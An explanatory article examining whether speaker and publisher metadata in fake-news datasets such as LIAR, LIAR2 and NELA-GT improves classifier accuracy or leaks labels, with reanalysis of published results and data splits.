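# Speaker and publisher identity in fake-news classifiers: better accuracy or a leaked label?

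## What is source metadata, and how can it mislead a classifier?

A fake-news classifier is a program that predicts how truthful a claim or news article is. Researchers train the model on thousands of examples, each with a label that gives the right answer, and then score its predictions on labelled examples they held back. Many classifiers use source metadata as well as the text. Source metadata is information about the speaker who made the claim or the publisher that ran the article, and it can include a name, party, job, website or record of past ratings.

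Including source fields seems sensible because people also consider who is talking. These fields can raise a classifier's score for several unrelated reasons, some of which disappear when the classifier is applied to material from outside its dataset.

### A claim and an article

One widely used collection of labelled claims is LIAR, which Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, drew from the American fact-checking website PolitiFact. It holds 12,836 short statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016, by politicians, pundits, campaign groups and social-media users. Earlier public collections of the same type had 221 and 300 items, too few to train a model on. The classifier has to choose one of six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false, or "pants on fire", which is PolitiFact's lowest. The first row in the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, looks like this:

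| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Statement | "Says the Annies List political group supports third-trimester abortions on demand." |
| Subject | abortion |
| Speaker | Dwayne Bohac |
| Job title | State representative |
| State | Texas |
| Party | Republican |
| Credit history | barely true 0, false 1, half true 0, mostly true 0, pants on fire 0 |
| Context | a mailer |
| Label | false |

The credit history counts the speaker's statements by PolitiFact rating, but has no count for "true". The totals include the current statement, according to the column list on GitHub for an extended version of LIAR.

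A text-only classifier takes the first line of the table as input and predicts the last. A classifier with metadata also takes some or all of the lines in between. Wang's neural network turned those lines into a list of numbers, joined it to a second list computed from the statement, and used the combined list to predict a rating.

News articles usually come with less metadata: the outlet's name, a date, a web address and sometimes an author. On 6 September 2018 the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, reported that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate from Alabama, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million for tricking him into appearing on a television programme. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, point out that the article was reliable and closely resembled what the BBC and others published that day. It is still labelled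 "unreliable" because Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, gives the Daily Mail a "low" score for factual reporting.

### Where the labels come from

LIAR has article-level labels, which means someone checked each item, whether article or claim, and gave it a verdict. A PolitiFact editor rated every statement and backed the rating with a written analysis and links to documents. Wang reviewed a random sample of these analyses and mostly agreed with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). So the verdicts look sound, but they take a long time to produce. Roughly a decade of PolitiFact's work yielded fewer than 13,000 rated statements.

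The Daily Mail story has a publisher-level label, which is a reliability rating of the whole outlet applied to every article it ran. The NELA-GT datasets work this way. Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) built the first, *NELA-GT-2018*, with software that checked outlets' RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of new articles) twice a day and saved 713,534 articles from 194 outlets over ten months. They based the labels on existing assessments of news outlets by eight organisations and websites, so nobody had to read the articles to label them.

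A year later, *NELA-GT-2019* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2020) added a three-way label based only on Media Bias/Fact Check. An outlet is labeled unreliable if that site lists it under conspiracy or pseudoscience, or rates its factual reporting low or very low. A mixed rating makes the outlet mixed, and a high or very high one makes it reliable. *NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022), the 2022 edition, has 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets, 337 of which have a rating. The average is about 4,900 articles per outlet, so one rating labels several thousand articles, and it also applies to anything the outlet publishes later without further work.

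Cost was one motive, but Nørregaard and colleagues also argued that fact-checkers concentrate on stories that attract attention and never see most of what a dubious outlet publishes. And propaganda can mislead through slant and omission, without any fabricated claims for fact-checkers to catch. Both are decent arguments for studying outlets, but they do less to justify giving each article its outlet's label, and Nørregaard and colleagues themselves called the copied labels "proxies". Media Bias/Fact Check bases its ratings on an outlet's wording, sourcing, choice of stories and political affiliation. Such a rating may describe the Daily Mail's habits fairly and still be wrong about the Moore story.

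### Shortcuts and label leakage

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task researchers want the model to learn, and it fails when the correlation changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate, while learning little about pneumonia itself. A news classifier does much the same thing when it recognises a publisher from its house style and has stored that publisher's rating.

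Shortcuts still mislead recent detectors. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on data in which a surface trait, such as a negative tone, accompanied falsehood, then tested them on data in which it accompanied truth. The traits were tone, writing style, topic and how predictable the wording was. In the writing-style test, the language model DeBERTa got 14.1% right on a dataset of true statements and distorted versions of them, compared with 97.8% after training on a random sample of the same size. The test is deliberately harsh, and the results varied. Reversing the style made no difference on five of the sixteen datasets, and accuracy rose on three. How much a detector relies on a shortcut evidently depends on its training data.

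Label leakage is information in the input that reveals the correct answer and would not be available in real use. The idea is older than fake-news research. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives a medical example in which a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it.

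Kapoor and Narayanan add that no general rule settles which features are legitimate, because the answer depends on the task and requires knowledge of the field. A speaker's name is usually available as soon as the claim is, so using it is not an obvious leak. A tally that already includes the verdict on the claim is a leak, because it doesn't exist until the fact-checker has finished. A classifier can also learn a shortcut without a leak. For example, the metal token on the X-ray did not reveal any patient's diagnosis, and any hospital could have supplied it in real use.

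### Four reasons a source field predicts the label

A metadata field sometimes includes the label that the classifier has to predict. For example, Bohac's credit history shows a single "false" rating, which is the verdict on the statement being classified. To prevent this leak, Wang told users to subtract the current label from the counts before running experiments.

In datasets with publisher-level labels, the source determines the label. Every Daily Mail article in such a dataset is labeled "unreliable" because the Daily Mail published it, so a lookup table with one row per rated outlet would score 100% without using the article text.

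Fact-checkers also do not choose claims at random. PolitiFact says it cannot check every claim and selects "the most newsworthy and significant ones". Its founding editor, Bill Adair, put it more bluntly in a 2009 interview quoted in Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checkers*, saying that if the staff think an official or a talk show host is wrong, they check it. If a senator makes ninety dull, accurate statements and ten doubtful ones, the data may therefore include mainly the doubtful ones.

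Even a very simple program can detect the effects of this sort of selection. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on FakeNewsNet, a dataset whose article-level labels come from fact-checking sites, using only the individual words in headlines. It reached about 78% accuracy, compared with 81% for a far larger language model that also used the article text. The words that pointed most strongly to "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and "jennifer". Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the fact-checking sites' selection of stories, since most of the unreliable articles had clickbait headlines about celebrities.

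Finally, some sources are less truthful than others. LIAR treats "chain email" as a speaker, and its credit history has 105 "pants on fire" ratings out of 172, compared with 9 out of 473 for Barack Obama. (Neither total includes statements rated plain "true".) Selection probably widens that gap, because few people ask a fact-checker about an unremarkable, accurate email, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

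One field can be predictive for several of these reasons at once. The chain-email tally reflects both how unreliable chain emails are and the preferences of PolitiFact's staff. It also includes the verdict on the email the classifier is classifying. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these effects.

### Random and source-disjoint splits

Which of these effects researchers can see depends on how they split their data. For example, a dataset might have ten publishers, A to J, with 100 articles from each. Five of the publishers are rated reliable and five unreliable.

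For a random split, the researcher shuffles all 1,000 articles and puts 800 into the training data and 200 into the test data. Each publisher then has roughly 80 training articles and 20 test articles. A classifier that learns the ten publishers' house styles and ratings can get nearly every test article right.

For a source-disjoint split, the researcher shuffles the publishers instead. All 800 articles from A to H go into training and all 200 from I and J go into the test, so no source appears in both. The classifier can no longer get the answer from its stored ratings for A to H. If publisher I is reliable and publisher J is not, a classifier that has learned only those ratings should get about half the test articles right.

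A score based on only two held-out publishers may depend heavily on which two the researcher picked, so it makes sense to repeat the test with others. Zhou and colleagues did so five times with real outlets, and for every model they tried, average accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower than with a random split.

Geirhos and colleagues use a toy network that sorts pictures of stars and moons to explain why a random split is such an easy test. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners, so the network learned to tell them apart by position. It scored very well on test pictures from the same batch, which had the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

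A random split is sometimes appropriate. Kapoor and Narayanan treat overlap between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns a population with the same overlap. Their example is a study that set out to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested its model on tissue from patients already in its training data. The case for a random split is weak for publishers. As Zhou and colleagues observe, anyone who already has ratings for a set of outlets can keep a list, so a classifier is needed only for outlets that are not on it. The case is stronger for politicians. People often want to check a new statement from a familiar senator, and a list of senators will not help much because the same senator says both true and false things. A random split of LIAR therefore tests something that people might want to know, though it gives little idea of how the classifier would do with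 a first-time candidate.

A source-disjoint split doesn't catch every leak either, because some are contained in the item itself. Bohac's tally, for example, would reveal the label even if the training data included no other statement of his.

Source metadata is useful to a classifier if it adds information about an item's truth that will still hold for new items and new sources. Let *y* be whether the item is true, *x* its text and *s* its source. The source adds information if P(*y* | *x*, *s*), the probability that the item is true given both text and source, differs from P(*y* | *x*), the probability given the text alone. The two probabilities have to differ among the items that people will actually run through the classifier, which may be quite unlike those in the dataset.

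A dataset with publisher-level labels cannot show this by itself, because it records a rating *r*(*s*) that depends only on the source, rather than *y*. The source's name will therefore look like a perfect predictor however true or false the articles are. A dataset with article-level labels records a fact-checker's judgement of *y*, but only for the items they picked.

A speaker's name may help a classifier label new claims from speakers in the training data, but it doesn't help with speakers who are absent from that data. A party, a job title or a count that includes only earlier ratings could in principle help with new speakers too.

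## How much does knowing the speaker raise accuracy on political claims?

On LIAR and its successor, LIAR2, a speaker's name, party or job adds a few percentage points of accuracy at most. The speaker's record of past ratings added nothing in the first study but 12 to 20 points in later ones. When researchers report a large gain from "speaker profiles" or "metadata", the gain may come from that record if the fields included it.

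### The first results

Wang divided LIAR into 10,269 statements for training, 1,284 for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 1,283 for the final test. The statements average about 18 words. Five of the six ratings are about equally common and "pants on fire" is rarer, so always picking the most common rating is right about 21% of the time.

The best text-only model was a convolutional network (CNN), which slides filters along the statement, each sensitive to certain short runs of words, and keeps every filter's strongest response. Wang's hybrid network adds a second branch, which passes the metadata through filters and then through a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sequence from both ends. Wang reported these accuracies, where 0.270 means 27.0% correct:

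| Model and input | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Most common rating every time | 0.204 | 0.208 |
| Support vector machine, text | 0.258 | 0.255 |
| Logistic regression, text | 0.257 | 0.247 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, text | 0.223 | 0.233 |
| CNN, text | 0.260 | 0.270 |
| Hybrid, text + subject | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| Hybrid, text + speaker | 0.277 | 0.248 |
| Hybrid, text + job | 0.270 | 0.258 |
| Hybrid, text + state | 0.246 | 0.256 |
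| Hybrid, text + party | 0.259 | 0.248 |
| Hybrid, text + context | 0.251 | 0.243 |
| Hybrid, text + credit history | 0.246 | 0.241 |
| Hybrid, text + all metadata | 0.247 | 0.274 |

Adding metadata to the text raised accuracy on Wang's test set by 0.4 points, from 0.270 to 0.274, or about five statements out of 1,283. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* statements is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), about 1.2 points here, so a different sample of statements could easily have put the text-only model ahead. Both models rated the same statements, which can make a small gap more meaningful, but a gap of five would be clear evidence of a difference only if the models were right and wrong on almost exactly the same statements. Wang concluded that combining metadata with text can bring "significant improvements", but published no significance test for the metadata, although there was one comparing the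 CNN with the support vector machine.

The validation scores are another reason for doubt. On the validation set, text plus all metadata did worse than text alone, and text plus speaker scored highest, at 0.277. Choosing a model by validation score, as is normal, would have meant choosing text plus speaker, which scored 0.248 on the test set.

With any single metadata field added to the text, Wang's hybrid model scored below the text-only CNN's 0.270 on the test set. This isn't good evidence that the fields do harm, because the two models also differed in their networks and training. The text-only CNN had 128 filters of each of three widths and made ten passes through the training data. The hybrid had filters of two widths, with the number of filters set to 10, and made five passes.

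Researchers still cite the 0.274 figure, but they don't always describe it the same way. *Pooling Attention* (2025) describes it as the result of a CNN "enhanced with speaker metadata", while *DRES* (2025) lists it in a comparison of text-based methods. The confusion hardly matters because the difference in accuracy is so small.

### One field accounts for most of the gain

A few months after Wang's paper, *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2017) reported a much larger improvement on the same data. Long and colleagues used an LSTM to process the statement and fed the speaker's profile into the network in two places.

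It enters first through attention, a way of giving some words more weight than others. After reading the statement, the LSTM has a list of numbers *h*ᵢ for each word *i*. The network then scores each word using *h*ᵢ, a vector *s* for the speaker's profile and a vector *t* for the topic:

*e*ᵢ = *v*ᵀ tanh(*W*ₕ*h*ᵢ + *W*ₛ*s* + *W*ₜ*t* + *b*)

Training sets the values of *v*, *b* and the three matrices *W*. The weight of word *i* is αᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ₖ), so the weights add up to 1. The network represents the statement as the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢ*h*ᵢ, so the same sentence can have a different representation for each speaker. For example, the network might give "coal" more weight when the speaker is a governor than when it is a chain email.

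The network also uses the profile as ordinary input. A second LSTM turns the profile fields into a vector, which the network joins to the representation of the statement just before predicting a rating. This route is more direct than the first, because the profile can make a rating of "false" more likely whatever the statement is about.

Long and colleagues tested four profile fields in various combinations, with and without attention. These are some of the test accuracies:

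| Profile fields | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| Party | 0.246 | 0.257 |
| Location | 0.245 | 0.268 |
| Job title | 0.247 | 0.257 |
| Party, location and job title | 0.275 | 0.279 |
| Credit history | 0.368 | 0.385 |
| Job title and credit history | 0.380 | 0.387 |
| Location, job title and credit history | 0.401 | 0.405 |
| All four | 0.399 | 0.415 |

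Without attention, party or job title alone changed the result by one to three statements, and location alone changed nothing. Party, job title and location together added 3.0 points, or about 38 statements. That gain may well be real, but it is not far outside what chance could produce. Credit history alone added 12.3 points, or about 158 statements, which chance can't plausibly explain.

Long and colleagues' abstract reports a "14.5%" improvement over the previous best model, meaning 14.5 percentage points (0.415 minus 0.270). They took 0.270 to be the score of Wang's network with speaker profiles, but it was Wang's text-only score. The correct figure is 0.274, which makes the improvement 14.1 points. Without credit history, their best model would have scored 0.279, just 0.5 points above Wang's, so 13.6 of the 14.1 points depend on that one field.

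Long and colleagues acknowledged that credit history is often unavailable in practice and wrote that the combinations without it are more important to look at. Yet their abstract lists credit history alongside party, title and location as though they had all contributed. Someone who read only the abstract would probably think that knowing a politician's party and job helps much more than it does.

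The two papers' results also conflict. Credit history added 12.3 points to Long and colleagues' plain LSTM, but Wang's hybrid with the same field scored 2.9 points below the text-only CNN. The difference in networks could be part of the reason. Long and colleagues may also have left the current verdict in the counts, since they do not mention subtracting it as Wang had advised.

### A fuller record of each speaker

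LIAR's credit history leaves out "true" ratings, so a speaker with forty of them looks the same as one with none. *Exploiting a speaker's credibility to detect fake news* (Kirilin and Strube, 2018) instead used a larger table of records, *Speaker2Credit*, which draws on PolitiFact's website as well as LIAR. Looking up a speaker by name, job, party and home state gives six counts, one for each rating.

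*A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (Oshikawa, Qian and Wang, 2018), which LIAR's creator co-wrote, reports a score of 0.415 for an LSTM with all of LIAR's metadata. Replacing the credit history with Speaker2Credit raised this to 0.457. That is a gain of 4.2 points, but the survey's text describes it as 21%. The larger number may have a different starting point, since 0.457 is 21 points above 0.247, which Long and colleagues wrongly listed as the score of Wang's text-only CNN. The survey also reports that the model gave more attention to the speaker's credit than to the statement.

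Oshikawa and colleagues list another 2018 comparison, by Karimi and colleagues, whose model's accuracy rose from 0.291 with text alone to 0.348 with all the metadata in LIAR. That 5.7-point gain again includes any contribution from credit history. A later paper, *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), cites Long and colleagues and a 2019 study by Hu and colleagues for the same pattern, in which credit history made a large difference and most of the other metadata made little.

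### LIAR2

The results from 2017 and 2018 are now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the data have improved. Xu and Kechadi (2024), in *LIAR2*, released an enlarged dataset of about 23,000 PolitiFact statements. It has a short description of each speaker, a credibility history that includes "true" ratings, and the fact-checkers' written justification for each verdict. The dataset's page on an archive of machine-learning results, Papers With Code 2's *LIAR2*, has test accuracies for each field on its own, for the statement plus that field, and for everything except that field:

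| Field | Alone | Added to the statement | Everything except this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.320 | – | 0.718 |
| Date | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.708 |
| Subject | 0.327 | 0.338 | 0.708 |
| Speaker | 0.331 | 0.348 | 0.704 |
| Speaker description | 0.328 | 0.367 | 0.717 |
| State | 0.298 | 0.333 | 0.710 |
| Credibility history | 0.506 | 0.524 | 0.619 |
| Context | 0.313 | 0.346 | 0.704 |
| Justification | 0.612 | 0.618 | 0.534 |

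With every field included, accuracy was 0.702.

The text-only model scored 0.320 on LIAR2 and Wang's scored 0.270 on LIAR, but LIAR2 is easier to guess. About 29% of its statements are rated "false", so always answering "false" would get roughly 29% right, compared with 21% for the most common rating in LIAR. The LIAR2 model is therefore only about three points better than guessing, whereas Wang's was about six points better.

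Adding the speaker's name to the statement gained 2.8 points, and adding the description gained 4.7. The test set has 2,296 statements and the standard error is about one point, so these modest gains are probably real. Adding the credibility history gained 20.5 points. Adding all the remaining fields except the justification to the statement and history gained only one more point (from 0.524 to 0.534).

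The first column includes several source-only baselines, classifiers that use source metadata but none of the text. The speaker's name alone did about as well as the statement alone. The credibility history alone scored 0.506, and adding the statement raised the score by only 1.9 points.

The 0.702 is not a realistic estimate for new claims, because the justification doesn't exist until someone has checked the claim. With the justification and the other fields available, accuracy was 1.6 points higher without the statement. For a classifier that has to judge claims before fact-checkers do, 0.534 is the more relevant figure, though it assumes the credibility counts contain only earlier verdicts.

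In *A Decision-Based Heterogenous Graph Attention Network for Multi-Class Fake News Detection*, Lakzaei, Haghir Chehreghani and Bagheri (2025) used the speaker profiles in the original LIAR to link statements into a graph with several types of connection. Their network selects which type to use for each statement. They report an accuracy about 4% better than existing methods, but this compares whole systems, so the gain could come from the network's design as much as from the profiles.

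### How well do models do from the text alone?

The value of a speaker field depends on how much a model can already learn from the words, and estimates of that vary. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025) excluded LIAR's metadata and tried nine standard algorithms on the statements alone. The best six-way accuracy was 0.262, slightly below that of Wang's CNN from eight years earlier. When they merged the six ratings into "real" and "fake", the best accuracy was 0.624, compared with about 0.56 for always answering "real".

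Several of these models had memorised their training data. Extra Trees, an ensemble of decision trees, classified 99.8% of the training statements correctly but 25.7% of the test statements. Hasan and colleagues think such models relied on names and slogans, though they did not test this directly.

Hasan and colleagues describe a weighted F1 of about 0.32 as a "performance ceiling" for text-only models. F1 combines how often a model is right when it predicts a rating with how many of the statements with that rating it finds. Weighted F1 averages this over the six ratings in proportion to how common they are. Other researchers have reported higher scores. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024), a thesis, found a best accuracy of 34.5% for six-way classification on LIAR without metadata, from a 2020 paper by Chernyavskiy and Ilvovsky. In September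 2025, *DRES* reported an F1 of 0.385 from text alone, counting all six ratings equally. Hasan and colleagues' ceiling is probably a limit of the older algorithms they tried.

The improvement in accuracy from 0.270 to 0.345 is 7.5 points, with no information about the speaker beyond what is in the statement. That is more than Long and colleagues gained from party, location and job title together, but well short of what they gained from credit history.

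All these models learned from LIAR's labels. Large language models can rate a claim without such training, and naming the speaker has had small and inconsistent effects on their accuracy. On LIAR's "true" and "false" statements, *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports that naming the speaker raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.7% to 70.6% and lowered GPT-3.5's from 64.5% to 62.3%.

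The full six-way scale is harder. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave language models more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims along with the name of whoever made each one. Models without web search or special training in reasoning had F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. When DeVerna and colleagues also supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score rose to 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models were often given the answer, much like the LIAR2 classifiers that could read the justification.

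## Does a speaker's credit history contain the answer?

In LIAR, a speaker's credit history often contains the answer. The counts cover the speaker's whole PolitiFact record when Wang collected the data, so they include the verdict the classifier has to predict and verdicts from years afterwards. Subtracting the current label from the counts, as Wang advised, removes the most obvious leak but leaves the later verdicts in, and the subtraction itself can reveal the label.

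### Speakers with a single rating

If PolitiFact has rated only one statement by a speaker, the credit history is simply the label. These are five rows from the copy of LIAR on Hugging Face:

| Speaker | Barely true | False | Half true | Mostly true | Pants on fire | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Skvarla | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | barely true |
| Daniel Mielke | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
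| Rana Foroohar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | mostly true |
| Carolyn Maloney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| Raymond Bateman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |

Skvarla, Mielke and Foroohar each have one count, and it matches the label. Maloney's five counts are all zero, which reveals the label just as clearly, because LIAR has no count for "true" and a speaker with no counts can only have had "true" ratings. The method fails for Bateman, whose "false" count belongs to another statement and whose "true" rating doesn't appear in the counts.

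Long and colleagues report 3,341 speakers, who average just under four statements each. The range is wide, since Barack Obama's counts add up to 473. Neither Wang nor Long and colleagues report how many speakers appear only once, the number that matters most here.

A block of 100 rows on Hugging Face gives a rough estimate of how many speakers have a single rating. In 22 of the rows, the counts add up to 0 or 1. Reading the label from the counts is correct for 17 of the 22, and the other five are all "true" statements by people like Bateman. If all 17 came from speakers with a single rating, and the block is typical, LIAR would have about 2,200 such speakers, two-thirds of the total. The real number could easily be several hundred higher or lower.

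The leak weakens as a speaker's record grows. Steve LaTourette, a former congressman, has three "half true" ratings and one "mostly true", so his statement must have one of those ratings or "true", which rules out half of the possible ratings. Wang's example is Mitt Romney, whose counts add up to 176, with at least 19 for every rating. The current verdict is a tiny part of that total, so his counts don't rule out any rating.

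A simple rule shows how much the leak could matter overall. The rule is to guess the speaker's most common rating for each statement, or "true" if all the counts are zero. This gets about 43 of the 100 rows right, counting a two-way tie as half. Always guessing the most common rating in LIAR would get roughly 21. The rule is right on 17 of the 22 rows with the smallest counts and about 26 of the other 78.

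With the current label subtracted from the counts, the same rule gets about 21 of the 100 rows right. Many rows now have only zero counts, and using the best single guess for those would raise the score to 25. The small sample gives a standard error of four or five points, but most of the rule's apparent success clearly came from counts that included the answer.

### Two descriptions of the counts

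*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* describes the counts differently from Wang, as covering the speaker's statements "in the training set". If the counts included only training statements, they would exclude a test statement's own verdict, and the leak could not raise test scores directly.

Under both descriptions, the counts should include the row's own label for most training rows. In the Hugging Face block, 83 rows have a label other than "true", and in 82 of them the speaker's count for that label is at least one. The exception is a row for the broadcaster Lou Dobbs, which is labeled "half true" although his "half true" count is zero. The counts therefore can't be a tally of the labels in the training data, because this row would have added one.

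The likely explanation is PolitiFact's second scale, which rates whether someone has changed position. Wang merged its three ratings, "full flop", "half flip" and "no flip", into "false", "half true" and "true". Dobbs's entry reads "On legalizing illegal immigrants", which is more a topic than a claim, and PolitiFact probably rated it a "half flip". That would explain why the entry is labeled "half true" even though PolitiFact's tally of Dobbs's half-true claims is zero.

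The counts seem to come from PolitiFact's own tally, as Wang's description implies, and probably include the test statements too. Because ratings were merged, subtracting the label from a speaker's counts can give an impossible result, such as minus one half-true statements for Dobbs.

### Who subtracted the label?

Someone who downloads LIAR could easily miss the need to subtract the current statement from the speaker's counts. Hugging Face's dataset page, *LIAR*, leaves its explanation of the fields blank and has no warning about the counts. In *Dataset Truthfulness Counts*, a discussion thread on the site, the user thecoder5311 asked what the counts meant and correctly guessed that they included the current statement, but mistook Obama's 163 "mostly true" ratings for "barely true" ones.

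The order of the columns can also cause mistakes. Wang's paper lists the counts as pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true, but the file lists them as barely true, false, half true, mostly true, pants on fire. Anyone who followed the paper's order would subtract from the wrong column for every rating except "false".

Published papers don't always make clear whether the current verdict was removed from the speaker's credit history. Wang says to remove it but doesn't say outright that the reported experiments did so, though it would be odd if they hadn't. Long and colleagues describe the field as covering a speaker's "past speeches", which leaves it unclear whether they removed the current verdict.

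They don't mention subtraction, but their paper is short and they may have followed Wang's instruction without recording it. The simple rule reached 43%, so unsubtracted counts could produce accuracy in the range they reported. That makes their result hard to interpret without knowing whether they subtracted. Running their model again with and without subtraction would settle the question. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* avoids the problem by leaving out all the metadata.

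### Reading the label backwards

Subtraction has a less obvious flaw. Suppose that PolitiFact has rated five statements by one speaker, three "false" and two "mostly true". After subtraction, the speaker's rows look like this:

| Label of the row | "False" count | "Mostly true" count |
|---|---|---|
| false (three rows) | 2 | 2 |
| mostly true (two rows) | 3 | 1 |

Every "false" row now has one set of counts and every "mostly true" row has another, so a classifier that recognises the speaker can learn that 2 and 2 means "false" while 3 and 1 means "mostly true". The counts still leak the label, but in reverse, because the correct rating is now the one with a count missing.

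In general, let *n*ₖ be the speaker's total for rating *k*, and let *h*ₖ be the count that remains after subtraction. Then *n*ₖ − *h*ₖ is 1 for the correct rating and 0 for the others. The classifier isn't given *n*ₖ, but it can be worked out from a single training row for the same speaker, which has both the reduced counts and the label. Adding the label back to those counts gives the totals, and comparing the totals with the counts on a test row gives the test label. A "true" statement has no count to subtract from, so its row shows the full totals, which also identifies it.

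A model can exploit the reverse leak only if the same speaker appears in both the training and the test data, as happens with a random split, and if the model can make fine distinctions. A decision tree can easily separate a count of 2 from a count of 3, but a neural network may have trouble distinguishing 162 "mostly true" ratings for Obama from 163. Wang's network did worse with the credit history than the text-only model did, so there is no sign that it exploited the leak. The leak is certainly in the data, but it is unclear how much it has affected published scores.

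Subtraction can also make a speaker's record look less useful than it is. The Agenda Project, a liberal advocacy group, has one "false" rating and one "mostly true". After subtraction, the record for its "mostly true" statement shows only the "false" rating, and the record for its "false" statement would show only the "mostly true". Predictions based on the record would be wrong both times. In five rows of the Hugging Face block, the correct rating was tied with one other as the speaker's most common, and subtraction left the wrong rating ahead in all five. So the simple rule's 21% score after subtraction probably underestimates how useful a record without leakage would be.

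Machine-learning researchers know this problem from other kinds of data. They often replace a category, such as a shop or a postcode, with the average label of the training rows in that category. A credit history does much the same for speakers. *CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) describes a "target leakage" that affected the existing versions of gradient boosting, a method that builds a model out of many small decision trees.

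CatBoost's remedy is to put the training rows in a random order and calculate each row's average from the rows before it. As *Evaluating categorical encoding methods on a real credit card fraud detection database* (2021) explains, CatBoost uses several such orders, so the same category can have different values at different stages of training. Fact-checks don't need a random order because they already have a chronological order.

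### Counting only earlier verdicts

LIAR's counts don't follow that order. The row for a mailer to Pennsylvania voters from Obama's 2008 primary campaign has the same 473 ratings as the rows for statements he made as president. Most of those verdicts did not exist when the mailer went out, and subtracting the current label removes only one of them. The job titles have a similar problem, since the mailer's row lists Obama's job as "President".

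A sound history counts only the verdicts that were available at the time. For statement *i*, the count for rating *k* should be:

*h*ₖ(*i*) = the number of other statements *j* by the same speaker that have rating *k* and for which *v*ⱼ < *t*ᵢ

Here *v*ⱼ is the date of PolitiFact's verdict on statement *j*, and *t*ᵢ is the date someone would run the classifier on statement *i*. The strictest choice for *t*ᵢ is the day the speaker made the statement. This rule already excludes the current verdict, so it doesn't have to be subtracted from the speaker's totals, and the classifier can't infer the verdict from which total was lowered.

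A statement and its verdict have different dates. The first row of LIAR comes from a PolitiFact article by Ashford-Grooms (2010), *Texas Rep. Dwayne Bohac says Annie's List supports "third-trimester abortion on demand"*, which dates Bohac's mailer to 4 October 2010 and the verdict to 20 October. If Bohac had made another claim on 10 October, a classifier run that day could not have used the "false" rating, but a credit history sorted by statement date would wrongly include it.

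LIAR has no date field, according to its column list on Hugging Face. The dates are on PolitiFact's website, and LIAR's ID numbers are a rough substitute. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* reports that PolitiFact's IDs from 21300 to 23300 run from about the end of September 2021 to the middle of November 2022, so the numbers seem to rise with time. LIAR's IDs follow the same pattern, with 451 for Obama's 2008 mailer and 13026 for a claim Donald Trump made at a forum in 2016. Sorting by ID would probably put most of the claims in chronological order.

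LIAR2 has a date field, which makes a dated history easier to build, although a single date per statement cannot separate the day of the claim from the day of the verdict. The dates also allow a quick check of the counts that come with the dataset. If a speaker's counts grow from one statement to the next, they may include only the verdicts up to that point, but if they are the same on every row, they are totals that include later verdicts.

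Speaker2Credit, the table from Kirilin and Strube, has no dates. It also adds a count for "true" ratings, which makes the leak worse if nobody subtracts the current statement's label from the counts. A total of 1 then always reveals the rating of the speaker's only statement, and cases like Bateman's no longer cause errors.

Histories limited to earlier statements would be much emptier. Each of LIAR's 3,341 speakers has a first statement, with none before it, so a history built from LIAR alone would be empty for at least 26% of the rows. This realistically reflects how often the information is missing. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* similarly notes that obscure sources, such as newly created bot accounts, may have no record to use.

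A fair test also has to split the data by date, training on earlier statements and testing on later ones. If a classifier trains on Obama's claims from 2015 and rates one from 2008, it can learn his later record through his name, even if the credit-history counts were built carefully. The published gains from credit history in the LIAR experiments are probably overestimates, though someone would need to repeat the experiments with a date split to check.

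### Fact-checkers choose what goes into the record

Even a perfectly dated record contains only the statements that fact-checkers chose to examine. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* gives this as a reason for excluding speaker metadata, because a model that learns from a selective record may do well on PolitiFact's data but poorly elsewhere.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. A senator makes 1,000 factual statements, of which 50 are false. Fact-checkers examine 40 of the false statements and 20 of the true ones:

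| | False | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Checked statements | 40 | 20 | 67% |

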